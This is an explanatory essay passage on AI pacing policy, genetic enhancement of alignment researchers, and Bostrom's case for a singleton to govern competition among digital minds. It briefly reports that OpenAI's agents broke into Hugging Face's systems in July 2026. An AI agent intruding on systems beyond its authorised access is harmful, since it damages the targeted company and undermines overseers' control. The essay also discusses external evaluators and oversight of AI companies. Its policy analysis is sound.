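Access would probably be unequal at first, because IVF with genetic testing is expensive and wealthier families would use it sooner. Benson-Tilsen warns that if only a few people had a powerful enhancement, a group with bad aims might capture it, or those who had it might begin to ignore everyone else's moral standards. He thinks wide access would reduce the danger, because most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, and a more capable majority would be better able to restrain the few who do.

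His argument therefore needs many enhanced people, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares at one point imagine "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". A small team would be quicker to assemble and easier to screen, but it would also be the sort of privileged minority that Benson-Tilsen warns about. Wide access would reduce that danger, but it would take more time and money, and more enhanced people might join AI companies.

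AI could also bring enhancement sooner. AI trained for biology might work out how to reset the chemical marks in eggs grown from stem cells, or how to get gene editors into the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome such limited systems. But AI couldn't make a child grow up faster, so it would save the most time on methods that work in adults. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares think, enhanced adults would need time to work on alignment, which they wouldn't get if the AI race continued.

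Others might conclude that enhancement can wait, because a superintelligent AI that did what people wanted could presumably work out how to raise human intelligence within a few years, and more safely than biologists could today. That is a good reason not to hurry only if alignment will be solved without enhanced humans, since enhancement that came after superintelligence would be too late to help solve it.

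### Bostrom's remedies for harmful competition

Solving alignment would not by itself end competition between digital minds. Copies that give up everything but work could crowd out those that enjoy life. Bostrom considers two ways to protect what he calls eudaemonic minds, which stay conscious and still value things like friendship and art. Society could prevent harmful variants from arising, or change conditions so that eudaemonic minds do at least as well as their rivals.

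Bostrom rejects prevention as a complete solution. Even if copying were perfect, learning would still produce new kinds of mind. Ruling them all out might require banning personal experiment and every kind of social change, which he thinks would be undesirable in itself. He also sees no ethical way to remove the people who would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Prevention can still help against specific dangers. He suggests, for instance, that laws might forbid building a powerful AI whose goals are hostile to human values.

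The second method relies on taxes and subsidies. A tax on outsourcing one's thinking would discourage it except where it brought the greatest benefit, whereas a ban would sacrifice the efficiency that outsourcing often brings. The revenue could support eudaemonic minds. Suppose two groups each have 100 units of resources. The group devoted to work grows by 10% per cycle, and the eudaemonic group does not grow at all. After one cycle they have 110 and 100. If the government transfers 5 units, about 4.5% of the working group's resources, to the eudaemonic group, both have 105 and each keeps half of the total.

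Bostrom thinks too few of the people who value a eudaemonic way of life would pay for it themselves. Millions of people might want minds that live this way to exist in the distant future, but each would realise that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it is a standard argument for funding things like national defence through taxes.

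But a country that imposed the tax alone could be outgrown by its neighbours. In the example, the taxed economy grows by 5% per cycle. If a neighbour of the same size has only minds devoted to work and grows by 10%, the taxing country falls from half of the combined economy to about 9% after 50 cycles and to less than 1% after 100. Selection between countries has then replaced the selection between individuals that the tax stopped. Bostrom expects some governments to foresee this and abandon the policy before they fall behind.

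Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can survive policies that make it less productive. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. Bostrom says it might interfere very little with daily life.

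He also considers what might happen without a singleton. Eudaemonic minds and other minds would be unlikely to fight as two united sides, and might instead form mixed alliances. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, for example by letting others inspect and alter their motives. Some eudaemonic minds could then bargain for a secure place in the winning alliance. But a permanent alliance with no remaining rivals is already a singleton, and the world would have reached it through a destructive war.

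Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could also become a permanent tyranny. War or economic failure has ended many oppressive governments, including Nazi Germany, which lost a war, and the Soviet Union, which fell behind richer rivals. A world government would have no rival to defeat or outperform it, and to be stable it would also need to prevent challenges from within. These features would let it protect worthwhile lives, but they would also let a bad ruler stay in power indefinitely. Better surveillance and lie detection, which Bostrom thinks could make a singleton easier to create, would also be useful to a tyrant.

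Bostrom does not recommend creating a singleton now. He says nobody knows whether competition would eliminate what people value, and that even if it would, the right policy now is a separate question. A narrow agreement, such as a worldwide limit on copying minds, would be less dangerous than a government with general powers. It would still need inspectors who could find violations anywhere, and a way to deal with a powerful country that refused to comply.

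### How much time pacing could buy

Stopping AI for long enough to raise enhanced researchers would take an agreement of the same kind. The proposals of 2026 were much more modest. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that a sequel set out five things AI legislation should include, and that OpenAI had agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators.

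Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It also wants AI companies to be legally required to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Publishing these signs might help outsiders notice an acceleration earlier, but it would slow development only if a government or company acted on them.

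Anthropic's own rules show how limited such action can be. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. As Rodriguez describes them, these plans would not stop the research. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. Two months later, METR's best estimate put the company almost exactly at the threshold, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it had already passed it.

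Governments had done little to slow AI development by late 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump and leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. State laws requiring independent audits were taking shape, and Congress was still arguing about them. Mother Jones notes that groups like METR could inspect AI companies only as far as the companies let them.

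Bostrom thought a series of disasters might persuade countries to cooperate more closely. The closest thing to a warning in 2026 came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its researchers' effort on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up after its response to the incident. That is a substantial change within one company, but OpenAI still released a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, later in the year.

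A modest slowdown could still be useful because it would give evaluators more time to test each new model and governments more time to pass laws. Inspection methods developed for a slowdown might later help enforce a longer stop, but only if countries wanted one.

Halving the pace of AI development would cause a delay far too short for genetic enhancement. If every company slowed down this much, so that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every eight months, AI would reach year-long tasks in 2031 instead of 2028. In 2031, a child selected as an embryo in 2027 would be about three years old.
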